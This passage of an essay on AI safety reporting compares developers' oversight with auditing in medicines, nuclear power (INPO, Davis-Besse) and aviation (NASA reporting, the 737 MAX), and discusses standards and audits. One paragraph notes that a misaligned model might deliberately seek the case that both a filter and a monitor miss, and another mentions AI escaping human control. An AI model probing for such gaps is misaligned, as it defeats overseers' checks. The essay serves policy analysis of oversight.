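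A safety case can become a formality. In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft that missed the danger. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. METR's reviews of Anthropic also counted a model's uneventful time in use as evidence of safety. That is reasonable as one piece of evidence, but the Nimrod caught fire despite its 30-year record.

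The American industry has a second, private system of checks. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), a team of 15 to 20 people, some borrowed from other companies' plants, visits each plant about every two years. The team watches the staff at work and in simulated emergencies. INPO then tells the company's chief executive what it found and rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety).

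INPO and the company keep the report and the rating confidential, but the industry's mutual insurer can read the report. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can go to its chief executive, then to its board, and then suspend its membership, which would make insurance harder to get. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the system's success to the involvement of chief executives and to tough private reviews, rather than to fines or public embarrassment. The chief executives care about one another's plants because an accident at one could turn the public against every plant.

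By INPO's own figures, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, while most plants had none by 2007. Over the same period, plants went from producing 63% of their maximum output to more than 91%. INPO was not the only influence on these improvements, since the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Safety also made financial sense for plants. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. AI developers may gain less from safety, because the safeguards that prevent misuse also annoy paying customers.

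Nuclear oversight failed at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had taken years, so INPO's teams probably visited during that time, and NRC inspectors worked at the plant throughout. The operator later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about earlier inspections of the lid, and paid $28 million. INPO called the event a "defining moment" and had every American nuclear plant review its safety culture.

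The public cannot check INPO's secret evaluations, so it matters whether the NRC also does its own inspections. In 1991 the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections. The NRC now plans fewer inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

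INPO also depends on companies wanting to join. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a government programme for new reactor designs, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Several of the others were Silicon Valley start-ups that had never built a reactor. A similar organisation for AI developers could likewise attract the cautious companies but not the newcomers.

### Aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

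Since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System has let pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report safety concerns in confidence. NASA runs the system, removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a database. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, generally won't punish someone for accidentally breaking a rule if they reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. People are willing to report because NASA can't fine them or take away their licences, and it doesn't tell the FAA who they are.

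These reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to write them, but they can reveal dangers that managers might not know about or might prefer to keep quiet. The OpenAI staff who noticed the message board could have sent an account to a body like NASA, and other developers could have looked for the same behaviour before the attack on Hugging Face. Some accounts might contain trade secrets, but editors could screen for them, as NASA's editors already do for details that could identify an airline.

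After a plane crash, government investigators take over. In the United States they work for the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the aviation regulator, the FAA, and often criticises it. The airline and the manufacturer contribute experts, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions. It can't make rules or impose fines, and courts can't use its finding of probable cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for people to speak openly. It has the flight recorders, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. By contrast, OpenAI chose the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack and asked them to examine only one week.

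The Boeing 737 MAX exposed a weakness in how regulators approve new aircraft. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts on its behalf. Boeing had added software to the MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful and let it act on the reading of a single sensor, but key FAA officials did not learn how much it had changed. Boeing also left the software out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

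A congressional committee found in 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised employees had noticed problems but had not told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines.

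The FAA also failed to act on a good risk assessment. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

Unlike Boeing's authorised employees, an embedded evaluator is paid by an outside organisation. But AI developers' own staff, whose careers depend on the company, still run most of the tests that governments and the public rely on. The Boeing case also shows why an assessor needs to know when a design changes. The FAA's early understanding of the software was roughly right, but the version that went into service was more powerful.

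### The four industries beside AI

| | Company accounts | Medicines | Nuclear power (US) | Aviation (US) | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Quarterly and yearly | Often six-monthly at first; 15 days for serious, unexpected cases | Hours after an event; INPO visits about every two years | After each accident; staff can report at any time | With major releases; Anthropic also every three to six months |
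| Standard format | Yes | Yes | Yes, for events | Yes, for accidents | No common one for public reports |
| Independent check | Auditors paid by the company, with a public inspector | Regulators who can inspect the original records | Resident government inspectors, and INPO | Government accident investigators; manufacturers' staff do some approvals | Voluntary, and only at some companies |
| Penalty for a false report | Prison, fines and lawsuits | Fines and prosecution | Fines, prosecution and loss of licence | Fines and prosecution | Modest fines in California, larger ones in the EU |
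| Protection for staff who report | Ban on retaliation | Ban on retaliation; some whistleblowers share in the money recovered | Ban on retaliation | Ban on retaliation; no penalty for many honest mistakes | California protects some safety staff |
| Public access | Full accounts and most inspection findings | Limited; the full reports go to regulators | Event reports, but no INPO ratings | Accident reports and anonymous staff reports | System cards and redacted risk reports |

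AI developers compare best with these industries on public access. Anyone can read a system card of more than 200 pages, while the full periodic report on a medicine goes to regulators and a nuclear plant's INPO rating goes to its chief executive. The older industries work harder to give a few qualified people the power to check the evidence behind a report. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains.

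The table makes the older systems look tidier than they are. They overlap, and regulators set them up at different times for different purposes. In several of the failures, the formal system worked as designed, but the important information came from elsewhere, such as an academic's calculation or a worker repairing a reactor lid.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference from AI is that these industries largely agree on which harms to look for. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) points out that nuclear risk assessments concentrate on damage to the reactor core, and that drug trials measure effects the company has named in advance. AI could do harm in many more ways, from helping to make weapons to escaping human control, and experts disagree about which are realistic.

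AI also lacks a record of accidents. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a drug company can expect about ten cases among its first 100,000 patients. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by counting cases, because that would mean letting several happen. Karnofsky adds that the most worrying systems don't exist yet, so nobody can study them.

Nuclear engineers have a partial answer to this. They have also seen very few core accidents, so they estimate the risk from smaller failures that happen more often. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the core is in danger only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood or the same maintenance mistake, both will fail about once in 1,000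 attempts.

An AI developer could analyse its own layers of defence in a similar way. It could measure how often a filter misses a dangerous request and how often a monitor misses a misbehaving agent, then look for causes that would defeat both. But unlike a faulty pump, a human attacker or a misaligned model might deliberately look for the one case that both layers miss. The resulting estimate would therefore be more reliable for accidents than for deliberate harm.

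AI products also change faster than medicines. A tablet sold in December is chemically the same as one sold in January, so two years of reports provide thorough information about one medicine, but Anthropic released two major models within three weeks in September 2026. If AI developers used the medicines timetable, with a report every six months and 70 days to write it, some of the information would be more than eight months old when regulators received it. The faster parts of the other systems, such as the nuclear plants' telephone calls, are easier to apply to AI.

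These differences matter less than they seem to, because most of the failures above had little to do with the difficulty of measuring risk. GlaxoSmithKline had the studies, Novo Nordisk had the patients' details, and Boeing knew how powerful its software was. AI developers likewise know which tests they ran and when their staff first noticed a problem. Outsiders could check such facts now, even though they disagree about the chance of a catastrophe.

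### Publish early, or agree a standard first?

Karnofsky accepted in 2024 that AI companies' safety policies were vague and poorly justified compared with those of older industries, but thought companies should publish them anyway. He argued that mature risk management might take decades to develop, and that companies that waited for it would probably have no risk management at all in the meantime. He wanted them to treat a safety policy like a product, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He argued that critics would do more good by asking how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed than by complaining about a lack of rigour.

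Karnofsky saw that governments can't easily work this way, since every change to a law means another political fight. He suggested, among other things, that laws require general features, such as outside audits, and let companies decide the details. California's SB 53 roughly follows this approach, though without the audits. In July 2025, after joining Anthropic, he made the related argument that companies should try out policies that regulators could later impose on everyone, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He had a personal stake even before he took the job. A note with his essay on the Carnegie Endowment's website (2024) discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

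Companies have since followed much of his advice. Many more have published frameworks, and several have revised theirs repeatedly. But most of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu counted weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. Software improves through quick releases because users complain when it breaks. A weak safety policy may cause no visible trouble for years, and the people most likely to complain are the company's own staff, who find it slow and expensive to follow. Frequent revision could therefore make a policy easier to follow without improving safety.

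Karnofsky's critics can also reply that if developers have flexibility but no standard, there is nothing to audit. Companies don't write the rule on when to record a sale, so an accountant can say that a company broke it. If a developer writes its own rule and can change it at any time, an auditor can only report whether the developer is following the latest version. For example, Anthropic extended its testing interval after missing a deadline, and an auditor who arrived after the change would have found nothing wrong.

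This reply goes a little too far, because only part of an audit needs an agreed standard. Brundage and colleagues define an audit to include both checking whether a company's claims are true and judging its practices against relevant standards. An auditor could check claims today, such as whether a filter was running on every platform or whether a score came from the model that went on sale. The auditor would need a standard only to judge whether the filter was good enough.

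The medicine safety report suggests how AI developers could share a standard format and still update it. Regulators and drug companies agreed on the first version in 1996, revised it in 2003 and replaced it in 2012. At any time, every company had to follow the same version, and no company could change it alone. AI developers could likewise agree on a list of sections and revise it every year, while each chose its own tests and thresholds. Each developer could also state in advance which test score would require which safeguard and how well that safeguard had to work, so that an auditor would have two numbers to check.

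Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They also want every audit finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding about a model's safeguards would expire when the company changed them. The FAA's early assessment of the 737 MAX should have expired in the same way when Boeing rewrote the software.
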